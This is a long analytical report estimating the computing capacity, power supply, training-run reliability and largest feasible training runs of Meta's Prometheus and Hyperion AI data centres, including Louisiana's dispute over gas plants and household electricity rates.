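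The early September version of the dataset on Globaia has a chip count, from which the speed and power of each chip follow. It put the first phase at 4,253,594 H100e and 1,676 megawatts, slightly above the current figures:

4,253,594 H100e ÷ 481,021 Rubin chips ≈ 8.8 H100e per chip

1,676 MW ÷ 481,021 Rubin chips ≈ 3.5 kW of IT power per chip

A B300 provides about 2.5 H100e and needs 2.2 kilowatts. A Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a B300 at 8-bit precision but needs only about 1.6 times as much power. Hyperion gets about 2,540 H100e per megawatt, 2.2 times as much as Prometheus, which gets about 1,140.

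An October revision to the estimate for another site shows how much projected computing capacity depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions, records that the projection for a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, fell from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e, while the power estimate stayed the same. Epoch AI had named Meta as the site's probable owner, though it marks this as speculative, and had replaced some of the Rubin chips in its projection with 202,000 B300s. At 2.2 kilowatts each, they would need about 444 megawatts, very close to the 448 megawatts of the three buildings due in November 2026. Epoch AI kept Rubin chips in its projection for the four buildings due a year later.

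Hyperion could also get older chips if its first buildings open early. If Buildings 1 and 2 are 400 megawatts each and start in the first half of 2027, together they would provide about 2 million H100e with Rubin chips, but only about 900,000 with B300s. Even the lower figure would exceed Epoch AI's latest estimate for all of Prometheus.

### What a delay or an older chip would do

The table below keeps the power at 1,632 megawatts and changes only the chips and the opening date. For a late opening with newer chips, it uses the H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI expects at two OpenAI sites. Epoch AI expects about 2,900 at a site in New Mexico due at the end of 2028, and nearly 4,000 at Shackelford County, Texas, for buildings that open from April 2028 onwards.

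| Case | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| On time, all Rubin | 4.1 million H100e | 4.1 million |
| On time, power split equally between Rubin and B300 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| On time, all B300 | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| A year late, all Rubin | None | 4.1 million |
| A year late, newer chips | None | 4.8 to 6.5 million |

If Meta used an older chip, Hyperion would have less than half its expected computing power until the hardware was replaced. A one-year delay would leave it with none in 2028, but the site might then open with more than Epoch AI now expects, because Meta could buy faster chips for the same power supply. The delay would still matter in a race with other companies, which would be installing the same newer chips in 2029.

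Epoch AI's estimates have also changed, though less than this. In November 2025 it expected the finished site to have 5 million H100e. In a mid-2026 ranking of the largest sites by computing power, it estimated 3.7 million for January 2028. It raised that estimate to 4.25 million in early September and lowered it to 4.14 million later that month. The opening date stayed the same throughout. Epoch AI's usual margin for power, a factor of 1.4 either way, would by itself put the first phase between about 3.0 and 5.8 million H100e with Rubin chips, but the grid connection makes the top of that range unlikely.

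### Seven more gas plants

Meta and Entergy announced the power supply for the expansion on 27 March 2026. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reported that seven more combined-cycle plants would bring the total to ten, with 7.5 gigawatts of capacity, and raise the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30 percent. Meta also agreed to help fund up to 2.5 gigawatts of renewable energy, including batteries.

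In its filings, Entergy calls the original campus Project Laidley and the expansion next to it Project Evest. *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that four of the new plants would be near the data center and three at Big Cajun, an existing power station site in Pointe Coupee Parish. Entergy also wants to build three battery projects, another substation and more than 250 miles of high-voltage line, compared with about 60 miles for the first three plants.

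The seven plants are about the right size for a 5-gigawatt campus. They would generate about 5.2 gigawatts, while Meta would need another 3.4 gigawatts of IT power beyond the first phase, or 4.0 to 4.7 gigawatts with cooling and losses. Entergy has said publicly only that the extra demand exceeds 1 gigawatt.

Meta's load forecast is more exact and would have been the best available test of the 5-gigawatt plan, but the company has kept it out of public view. In early July an administrative law judge ordered Meta to hand over the evidence behind its forecasts of electricity use, investment and jobs. Meta argued that the commission did not need this evidence to decide whether the plants were in the public interest. On 12 August the commissioners sided with Meta by three votes to one (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*).

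The commission had already agreed in April to speed up the case. WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments* (2026) reported that a final vote would come in December. The faster schedule stemmed from an executive order by Governor Jeff Landry, and Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan told Louisiana Radio Network that it left enough time to make good policy. A hearing where witnesses would be cross-examined was due to begin on 7 October, and the vote is set for 16 December.

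That date is now in some doubt. Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, reported on 2 December that opponents had asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public. Even if they win, the first phase would keep its power supply, because the commission approved those three plants separately in 2025.

### The dispute over household bills

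Electricity costs are a bigger issue in Louisiana than in New Albany because Entergy's plants will belong to the shared system. Entergy intends to use the plants to supply other customers as well as Meta, and regulators can let it recover their cost through everyone's rates. If Meta's payments fall short, households and other businesses may have to make up the difference.

Entergy argues that Meta will pay more than its full cost of service. Its president, Phillip May, says the 20-year agreement will protect other customers from rate increases caused by Meta's demand. Entergy projects $2.65 billion in benefits for those customers. Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026) explains that this total combines the March deal with an earlier one, which Meta had valued at $650 million over 15 years. Meta's vice president for data centers,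 Rachel Peterson, said in March that the company had worked with Entergy from the start so that other customers would not pay Meta's costs. Meta has also promised $215 million for bill assistance and energy efficiency programs.

The opponents include the Alliance for Affordable Energy, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club. Some of their objections are to the arithmetic behind the $2.65 billion. That figure is the difference between two very large sums, so a small error in either can eliminate it. An expert witness for two of the groups testified that a 3.5 percent deviation from Entergy's assumptions would be enough, according to Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny*.

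Construction costs have already risen by far more than that. Entergy's first three plants were to cost $3.2 billion, or about $1,400 per kilowatt of capacity. In August 2026, S&P Global put the next seven at $12.9 billion, or about $2,500 per kilowatt. Higher costs would not hurt other customers if Meta's payments rose with them, so the opponents want to see the terms.

They also point to costs outside the main agreement. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* says that all of Entergy's customers will pay more than half a billion dollars for transmission that only the data center needs. The Sierra Club wants Meta to pay the full cost of such lines and of its fuel. In July, Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026) described a consultant's finding that the average bill could rise by $8 or more if Entergy goes ahead with buying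 a power plant in Texas.

The most serious disagreement is about what happens after Meta's contracts end. The gas plants should last 30 years, but the first agreement with Meta runs for 15 and the new one for 20. Opponents say the joint venture that finances the campus also lets Meta leave after four years. May's assurance covers only the 20-year term, not the years after it. If Meta renews, or if other customers need the power by then, the plants will still pay for themselves. If neither happens, the remaining cost will fall on Entergy's other customers. The Sierra Club has asked the commission to make Meta cover the plants' lifetime costs, which would remove that risk.

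The dispute matters to Meta's computing plans mainly because it could delay them. Tougher terms would raise the price of electricity, but Meta would probably accept them, given that it is spending more than $50 billion on the campus.

### When 5 gigawatts could arrive

Meta and the state gave no completion date when they announced the 5-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI leaves the expansion out of its projection and writes that it sees "no concrete evidence" so far of 5 gigawatts at Holly Ridge alone. The extra land, the early site work and a signed agreement for enough power are evidence that Meta intends to build the expansion. But Epoch AI's caution is reasonable, because Epoch AI counts buildings and equipment and has not yet identified any for the expansion.

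If Entergy finishes the first three plants in January 2028, as Epoch AI assumes, they will have taken a little over 28 months from approval. At that pace, if this month's vote is favourable, the first of the next seven would enter service around spring 2029 at the earliest. But Entergy would have to build more than twice as many plants at once, and the power from Big Cajun would not be available until new lines are built. The full 5 gigawatts is therefore very unlikely before 2030 and could easily come several years later.

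If every chip were a Rubin, 5 gigawatts of IT power would provide about 12.7 million H100e. The actual figure should be higher, because most of the expansion would open with chips that Nvidia has not yet released.

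## Checking whether the buildings can work on one training run

Meta can very probably pretrain a model across several Prometheus buildings at once, but it has not shown that it can use the whole site for a single pretraining run. The largest training test that Meta has described used about 98,000 GPUs, equal to a little under half of the roughly 214,000 chips that Epoch AI's August estimate implies for Prometheus. RL puts lighter demands on the network, and can run across all the buildings and probably across distant sites too.

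### Why the chips wait for one another

In pretraining, many copies of the model run in parallel. Each copy processes a different share of the text and computes its own proposed adjustments to the model, called gradients. The copies then add up their gradients and make the same adjustment, so they are identical when the next step begins. The method is called synchronous training because no copy can continue until it has the gradients from all the others.

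*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step at Meta's largest scale takes about 20 seconds on average. At that pace, a 90-day run would exchange gradients nearly 390,000 times. One late message delays every GPU in the run, because "the slowest transfer sets the pace for the entire job" (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026, *MetaRoCE*).

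GPUs also have to communicate within each copy, because a frontier model is too large for one chip and each copy occupies thousands. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes GPU communication as taking place in nested groups. In the innermost group, several GPUs split a single calculation and can do little else until they receive each other's results. In the middle groups, GPUs hold different layers or components of the model and pass intermediate results along. The outermost exchange, of gradients between whole copies, moves the most data, but most of it can happen while the GPUs are calculating.

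On Meta's network for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, a message takes 7 times as long between racks in the same zone as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. The innermost exchanges would slow training badly if they had to cross between buildings, but the exchange of gradients can usually tolerate the delay.

### The network, from rack to distant campus

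Prometheus's network has several layers, each covering a larger area than the last. The smallest is the rack system, in which 72 GPUs work as a single accelerator. The next is what Kan and colleagues call a region, a network that joins many racks within one data center room. Meta builds regions in two designs, only one of which has switches that schedule traffic before sending it.

Meta connects the networks of separate buildings through a layer of very large switches above the regions, which it calls backend aggregation. Kan and colleagues report that one group of these switches serves a single campus and can join up to five regions of the scheduled design or seven of the other. A central hub connects the six campuses, with a total capacity of around 22 petabits (22 million gigabits) per second, counting both directions.

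| Layer | What it joins | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rack system | 72 GPUs | The shortest |
| Region | Racks in one room | 1 to 10 microseconds |
| Campus | Up to five or seven regions | 5 microseconds per kilometre, plus switching |
| Nearby campuses | Five campuses within 6 km of each other | At least 30 microseconds at 6 km |
| Distant campus | A sixth campus, 75 to 80 km away | At least 375 to 400 microseconds |

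The delays in the last three rows follow from Kan and colleagues' figure of at least 500 microseconds for 100 kilometres. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through glass fiber, and better equipment cannot shorten that.

The links leaving a region also have less capacity than the network inside it. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a typical ratio of 4.5 to 1, so the links can carry less than a quarter of the traffic the network could send them. Si and colleagues give the equivalent ratio between zones as 7 to 1 for Llama 3 and 2.8 to 1 for the later network. Prometheus falls between the two, so its design still depends on keeping most traffic local.

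Long links need switches with more memory. When a switch fills up, it signals the sender to pause, but the data already in the fiber keeps arriving, along with everything sent before the signal reaches the sender. On an 80-kilometre link running at 800 gigabits per second, that amounts to about 80 megabytes. Meta therefore uses switches with deep buffers on its long links to store this data instead of dropping it.

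### Does distance confine pretraining to one region?

Kan and colleagues conclude that the delay in communicating with distant sites forces Meta to use asynchronous methods, in which parts of a job continue without waiting for the latest results from the others. They think pretraining can run synchronously in one region, while RL "can be spread globally quite easily".

There is a strong case that the buildings can work together on an RL run. In RL, many copies of the model attempt tasks separately. Each attempt may take minutes, so a delay of half a millisecond makes no difference. Each copy sends back its output and score, which is a small amount of data, and occasionally receives an updated version of the model. The copies may work from a slightly outdated model, which can make their attempts less useful for training, but engineers can limit how far behind they fall. The GPUs that update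 the model still need to be closely connected.

The limit on pretraining depends on what counts as a region, and it would be severe if a region is one room. There is no published GPU count for a region at Prometheus, but *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a comparable system that Meta has disclosed, with 83,000 GPUs in five buildings of four data halls each, or about 16,600 GPUs per building and 4,150 per hall. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*, a summary of a Meta talk, gives 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs for a zone in Meta's older network.

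A limit of about 4,000 GPUs is implausible, because Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 16,000. Even with faster chips, one such hall would have less computing power than Meta used for that model. Kan and colleagues probably mean a group of neighbouring buildings when they discuss pretraining, which is closer to Meta's usage. Meta describes Prometheus as several buildings "in a single larger region", and its example of the aggregation layer connects networks in five buildings. Five buildings like those in Lockwood's entry would hold 83,000 GPUs.

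Salpekar and colleagues, who mostly work at Meta, provide better evidence that pretraining can span multiple buildings. Their method keeps all the GPUs of one model copy in the same zone or building and puts different copies in different buildings, so only the gradients have to travel between buildings. They built it for models with 70 billion to 900 billion active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses for each piece of text) and measured its recovery from failures on 98,000 GPUs.

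Delay alone would not rule out the sixth campus either. Even 500 microseconds is one forty-thousandth of a 20-second step, though each exchange involves many messages in sequence and would incur the delay repeatedly. The links also appear to have enough capacity. A model with 2 trillion parameters produces 32 terabits of gradients at 16 bits each, which one hundredth of Prometheus's 22 petabits per second could carry in about 0.15 seconds. A real run would need a larger share of the network because dozens of copies would exchange gradients at once, but the exchange would still fit within a step.

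Kan and colleagues are probably too strict if they mean that physics confines synchronous pretraining to a single campus. Their conclusion may still describe what Meta does, because engineers have good reasons to keep a run's hardware close together. Each additional long link can fail or become congested, and a brief problem on one link delays the whole run.

### The largest run Meta has described

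The typical Meta training job grew from 128–512 GPUs in 2022 to 16,000 in 2023, according to a presentation on Meta's hardware by Arnold and Bowman (2025). *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives a figure of 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring job of about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on effective training.

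The largest regular pretraining job with a published size therefore used about 32,000 GPUs, and the largest test used 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues refer to "our experience training on O(100K) GPUs", so Meta has probably used clusters of about that size for more than tests. Si and colleagues, working on Llama 4, also report results at a scale of 96,000 GPUs.

Meta's claims for Prometheus go much further. Lee and colleagues write that its GPUs already function as a single machine and that the planned million will work "in lockstep". They also report that Meta trained Muse Wonder, the frontier models it released in October 2026, on the first phase of the site, but they don't say how many GPUs the run used. GPUs on a single network can still run many separate jobs, so their description doesn't show that one job has ever used all the GPUs at the site.

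Hyperion should make the distance problem easier. Each of its 400-megawatt buildings would have power for roughly 80,000 to 115,000 Rubin chips, depending on whether the 400 megawatts includes cooling, so one building could hold a job about as large as Meta's biggest test. The copies of the model would exchange gradients over hundreds of metres instead of kilometres.

### Failures set a second limit

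A synchronous run stops when any one of its GPUs fails, so a larger run stops more often. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports that Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3, of which 419 were unexpected. That is about one unexpected interruption every three hours, and Meta traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

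Reliability figures are easiest to compare in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. For Muse Wonder, Lee and colleagues report about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. The conversion to a particular run is a division:

8,000 GPUs × 24 hours ÷ 47,000 ≈ 4 interruptions a day

47,000 ÷ 100,000 GPUs ≈ 0.47 hours, or one interruption every 28 minutes

Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure to more than 54,000 GPU-hours between failures, which would lengthen the time between failures from 28 minutes to 32. Llama 3's training run had 466 interruptions, or one about every 44,500 GPU-hours. Prometheus's much more complex racks therefore fail about as often per GPU as the older machines did, and each GPU does about 2.5 times as much work between failures.

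The older hardware has sometimes been more reliable. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for the 32,000-GPU job, or about 83,000 GPU-hours between interruptions if each server had the usual eight GPUs. For a job of 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes, or 30,000 GPU-hours between failures. The rate changes with the machines and their age, so no single figure will hold for every run.

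Some of the worst faults don't stop the run. A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the exchange of gradients then spreads the mistake to every copy of the model. In the 32,000-GPU job, these and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values.

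Synchronous training also makes power demand rise and fall, because the GPUs calculate and pause together. Vashishtha notes that Llama 3's training made power use swing by tens of megawatts. A large run in Prometheus's southern tents could therefore put considerable strain on their off-grid gas plant. The batteries beside the plant may be there partly to smooth these swings.

### Spare GPUs and dropped copies

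With each failure, a run normally loses the work done since its last checkpoint, or saved copy, plus the time needed to find the fault, replace the machine and restart. In the cluster that Quirk and colleagues model, the program saves every 250 seconds, takes 60 seconds to detect a fault and needs 6 minutes to restart. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the run loses about 9 minutes each time.

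With spare machines, the run doesn't have to wait for a repair, which takes 24 hours on average in the same model. Meta's engineers compared several ways of providing spares for a cluster of 73,728 GPUs, in four zones of 256 racks. The best arrangement used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept 8 idle. When a machine fails, a spare in the same rack takes over, and the other GPUs can keep their places in the run.

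Keeping 8 of the 72 GPUs in each rack idle as spares produced about 2 percent more useful output than using all 72. It cut the capacity that the cluster needed to hold back as whole spare racks from 8.6 percent to 1.4 percent. The working GPUs also ran 3.4 percent faster because they could use the power that the idle ones did not need. Prometheus uses racks of the same size, so a count of its installed chips probably overstates the number working on a run at any one time.

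Even with spares, a run has to restart after a failure, and restarts take longer as the run grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At the larger size, a full restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time.

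Their solution drops only the model copy that contains the failed GPU. The other copies continue with slightly less data per step while the damaged one recovers. The recovered copy then collects the model's current state directly from the healthy GPUs while they work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the combined gradient from the others, and makes the same adjustment as they do. All the copies are then identical again, and the healthy ones have barely had to wait.

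In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. It also makes the amount of data vary from step to step, which could in principle harm the model. The researchers saw no significant loss of final quality, but they tested this with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated to the full size.

### What the goodput figures imply

Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85 percent for Muse Wonder's pretraining and above 90 percent for its RL. The difference would make sense if one of the copies attempting tasks in RL can fail without stopping the others.

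Quirk and colleagues' best arrangement achieves only 68.5 percent on a similar-sounding measure, but that measure counts idle spares as lost capacity. Excluding the spares raises the figure to about 78 percent. Lee and colleagues do not define their measure explicitly, but it appears to describe the progress of a run. If so, the GPUs held in reserve are an additional loss.

The pretraining figure gives a rough upper limit on the size of the run. For jobs of every size, the table uses 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions and the 10- and 3-minute pauses from the 98,000-GPU test. It leaves out the work repeated after a full restart, and it overstates the losses of smaller jobs because they restart faster.

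| GPUs in the run | Time between interruptions | Time lost with a full restart | Time lost when one copy drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5 hours 53 minutes | 3% | 1% |
| 32,000 | 88 minutes | 11% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 35% | 11% |
| 214,000 | 13 minutes | 76% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes | No progress | No progress |

A run with full restarts could use at most about 42,000 GPUs while losing less than 15 percent of its time. If Meta dropped single copies of the model instead, the limit would be about 141,000. Muse Wonder's pretraining probably took place before the first tents opened in August, when Epoch AI's estimate for the site corresponded to about 168,000 chips. Meta could then have used most of the site within the same loss limit, but only by dropping single copies and only if the network could support it. Faster recovery since the February paper would raise these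 limits, and any other losses counted in goodput would lower them.

The last row shows a problem with Meta's plan to run a million GPUs in lockstep. Even at 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, the run would be interrupted every 3.2 minutes, and a 3-minute pause each time would leave almost no time for training. To keep losses near 15 percent, Meta would need to cut the pause to about half a minute, make the hardware several times more reliable, or do some of each. Pauses may shrink if each failure affects a smaller part of the run. For now, Meta's published methods cannot support a single pretraining job of that size.

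### Links of up to 2,000 kilometres

Meta plans to connect its largest campuses to one another, including sites up to 2,000 kilometres apart, according to Kan and colleagues. In Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, a Meta executive described a similar plan with millions of GPUs spread over multiple regions. Prometheus and Hyperion are roughly 1,200 kilometres apart, so the plan could in principle let them work on the same training run.

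Some of the technology needed to connect the buildings exists. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, report that Meta has built regional backbones for distances beyond the reach of its aggregation layer. Srinivasan and colleagues describe MetaRoCE, a new communication protocol designed for a million GPUs and longer distances. Older protocols rely on data arriving complete and in order, and pause the sender to avoid losing any. MetaRoCE sends packets over many routes at once, accepts them in any order and resends those that go missing, so it does not need the pause signals that make long links difficult.

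At 2,000 kilometres, a message takes at least 10 milliseconds each way, about 1,000 times the longest delay within a region. Each site could complete many pretraining steps before exchanging results, which would reduce waiting and traffic. But the models at different sites would diverge between exchanges, and combining them might produce less improvement per step than ordinary synchronous training. Meta's published tests cover nearby buildings, and it has not reported a frontier pretraining run over a comparable distance.

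RL is a much more likely first use for the long links. Once Hyperion opens, Meta could pretrain a model there and send copies to Prometheus to attempt tasks. Both sites would then contribute to the same model without their GPUs exchanging gradients at every step.

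## Estimating the largest training run each cluster could support

Meta could have trained a single model with about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by using every working chip at Prometheus for 100 days, at the site's August 2026 size. On the same assumptions, the finished site could support a run of about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and Hyperion's first phase about 9 × 10^27. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run of known size, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

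These estimates are upper limits for a whole training run, from pretraining through RL. All three use the same few inputs, so a reader who doubts an input can replace it and recalculate.

### The formula and where its values come from

Total FLOP = peak speed × share of chips used × utilisation × goodput × seconds

Peak speed is how fast the installed chips could compute if none ever waited, failed or sat idle. The next three terms reduce that figure to account for losses in a real run.

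Epoch AI gives a peak of 1.06 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second for Prometheus on 31 August. The calculation starts by halving this, because the site's Blackwell chips run at half speed on 16-bit numbers. Most frontier runs probably use 8-bit numbers, but moving a program to 8 bits rarely doubles its real speed, since some steps still need the higher precision and the chips still have to wait for one another. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) handles the same uncertainty by treating 16-bit training at 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit training at 25 percent as interchangeable, because both perform the same number of operations per second.

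Utilisation is the least certain value. It ranges from 20 to 60 percent in Epoch AI's historical data. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, assumes 40 percent for pretraining in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). This estimate uses 35 percent, which is close to the geometric mean of the historical range. That may be too high for RL, where the model spends much of its time writing out solutions. Nesov notes that memory speed limits how fast a large model can write, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

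The share of chips in use is 64 out of 72, because Meta's engineers favoured keeping eight spares in each rack, or 11.1 percent of the chips. *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, supports this. Citing The Register and Meta's own information, it reports that more than 11 percent of the accelerators at Prometheus have failed or are idle, waiting to replace others.

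Goodput is 85 percent, the level that Lee and colleagues say Meta exceeded when it pretrained Muse Wonder.

The 100-day run length is Epoch AI's starting assumption, based on GPT-4 and Grok 3. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Competition also favors shorter runs, because a lab that trains for nine months can't release a new model every few months.

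### Prometheus

For the site as it stood on 31 August, the calculation is:

1.06 × 10^21 ÷ 2 = 5.3 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits

5.3 × 10^20 × 64/72 ≈ 4.7 × 10^20 with the spares removed

4.7 × 10^20 × 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 useful operations per second

1.4 × 10^20 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

The useful speed is about 13 percent of the peak that Epoch AI lists. A run at that speed would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over eight days and match Grok 4's training compute in 41 days. Epoch AI's usual margin of error for power, a factor of 1.4 either way, would alone put the estimated training compute between about 0.9 and 1.7 × 10^27 operations.

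The site has probably grown since. If the tents scheduled for 30 November are all working, as Epoch AI assumes in its current list, Prometheus has 770,000 H100e and the largest possible run rises to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The more cautious estimate of 710,000 H100e gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Prometheus | H100e | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | 536,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 770,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
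| July 2027 (projected) | 989,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Third quarter of 2028 (projected) | 1,164,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

Meta's plan for a million GPUs would go well beyond the last row. If they were all B300s, they would support a training run of about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

The later rows are somewhat optimistic because they keep goodput at 85 percent while the number of chips more than doubles. Excluding spares, the finished site would use about 414,000 chips. At Meta's improved failure rate of one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a run of that size would stop about every 8 minutes. If each interruption paused the run for 3 minutes, as in Meta's largest test, goodput would fall to about 62 percent and the estimate to 1.9 × 10^27. To reach 2.6 × 10^27, Meta would have to shorten the pause to about 70 seconds or make the hardware more reliable.

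The problem is much smaller at the August size. About 190,000 chips would have been in use, and the same arithmetic gives a goodput of 82 percent, close to the assumed 85 percent.

### Hyperion and the trouble with halving

Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first phase to have a peak speed of 8.20 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. The same steps give 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP for a 100-day training run, which would pass California's threshold in about 26 hours.

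But halving was a rule for Blackwell chips, and Hyperion will probably have Rubin chips. Nesov puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, where earlier chips had a ratio of 2. The size of the largest run at Hyperion therefore depends heavily on how Meta trains:

| How the run uses Rubin chips | Hyperion's first phase, 100 days |
|---|---|
| 16-bit throughout, 35% utilisation | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
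| 8-bit, 17.5% utilisation (same as halving) | 9.4 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit throughout, 35% utilisation | 1.9 × 10^28 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin chip is about 1.6 times as fast as a B300 but needs about 1.6 times as much power, so Hyperion would get no more 16-bit training out of each megawatt than Prometheus does. Hyperion's advantage per megawatt comes almost entirely from arithmetic in 8 bits or fewer, which gives Meta a strong reason to train at those precisions.

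Meta may still struggle to keep Rubin chips as busy as the older ones. By Nesov's figures, Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB200's, but its memory bandwidth is only 2.75 times as high, so the chips could spend more of their time waiting for data. For Hyperion, 35 percent utilization in 8-bit training therefore looks high, and 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP seems a reasonable middle estimate, though the reason differs from the one for halving the Prometheus estimate.

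The first phase would have about as many chips as the finished Prometheus, though faster ones, so with today's failure rate and recovery time its goodput would also be about 62 percent. Failures would therefore cut the middle estimate to 6.8 × 10^27.

Meta may be able to start a large run in Louisiana before the whole phase is finished. If the two most advanced buildings open in the first half of 2027 with Rubin chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, they could support roughly 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. With B300s, the figure would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Five gigawatts of Rubin chips would support about 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP.

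### The assumption that matters most

The next table changes one thing at a time in the August estimate for Prometheus.

| Change | Result | Compared with 1.2 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month limit (8.6 months) instead of 100 days | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 times |
| 8-bit training at 35% utilisation | 2.4 × 10^27 | 2 times |
| 60% utilisation | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.7 times |
| 20% utilisation | 6.9 × 10^26 | 0.57 |
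| 50-day run | 6.1 × 10^26 | 0.5 |
| Full restart after every failure | 5.9 × 10^26 | 0.49 |
| Pretraining confined to one region | 4.7 × 10^26 | 0.39 |
| A quarter of the site | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.25 |

The estimate depends most on the share of the site that goes to one run. Meta doesn't publish that share, which could be anything up to the whole site. A job of 32,000 GPUs, the largest regular job whose size Meta has disclosed, would reach only about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on these chips. Precision can change the Prometheus result by a factor of two, and utilisation can change it by a factor of three across its range, but some evidence is available for estimating both.

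Nesov assumes that a leading company devotes 15 to 33 percent of the computing power it controls to its largest pretraining run, so a quarter is a plausible share. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Compute* reports that the bulk of Meta's new capacity still goes to MSL, but a lab also needs chips for experiments, testing and RL on other models.

The one-region row assumes a region of five buildings with 83,000 GPUs, like the cluster Lockwood describes. Meta wrote in February that the region at Prometheus would connect "tens of thousands of GPUs", which fits that size. The row covers only pretraining. The rest of the site could do RL for the same model, so the full training run could be much larger.

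Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that, contrary to the common view, a large pretraining run does not need one continuous site. If that is right, Meta could overcome the regional limit through engineering, and the share of its chips used for a run would depend on what else Meta wants to do with them.

A 50-day run would not be unusual for Meta, which pretrained Llama 3 in 54 days. If the run also used only a quarter of the August site, it would total 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth of the headline estimate and just above California's threshold. Meta could do two consecutive runs of this size in the same 100 days while using the other three-quarters of Prometheus for something else.

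At Hyperion, numerical precision matters almost as much as the share, because the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit training could change the estimate by a factor of 4.4.

### What analysts have forecast about Meta

Most forecasts about Meta itself concern the size of its clusters, so they have to be converted into estimates of training runs. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) described Prometheus as a 1-gigawatt training cluster in *Meta Superintelligence*, published on 11 July 2025, three days before Zuckerberg announced the sites. They expected the growth in Meta's training FLOP to rival even OpenAI's.

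Blocks and Files' *Meta superintelligence push to drive huge demand for storage* quotes figures of 500,000 GPUs, 1,020 megawatts and 3.17 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The power is almost identical to the 1,022 megawatts that Epoch AI now projects for the finished site, but the computing speed is 38 percent higher. About 7 percentage points of that difference come from the larger number of chips, and the rest comes from a higher speed per chip (6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, against Epoch AI's 4.9 × 10^15).

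SemiAnalysis doesn't state the precision behind its figure, but it is very unlikely to be 16-bit, because a Blackwell chip reaches only about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at that precision. If the figure is an 8-bit speed, the formula gives a largest run of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP using Epoch AI's figure.

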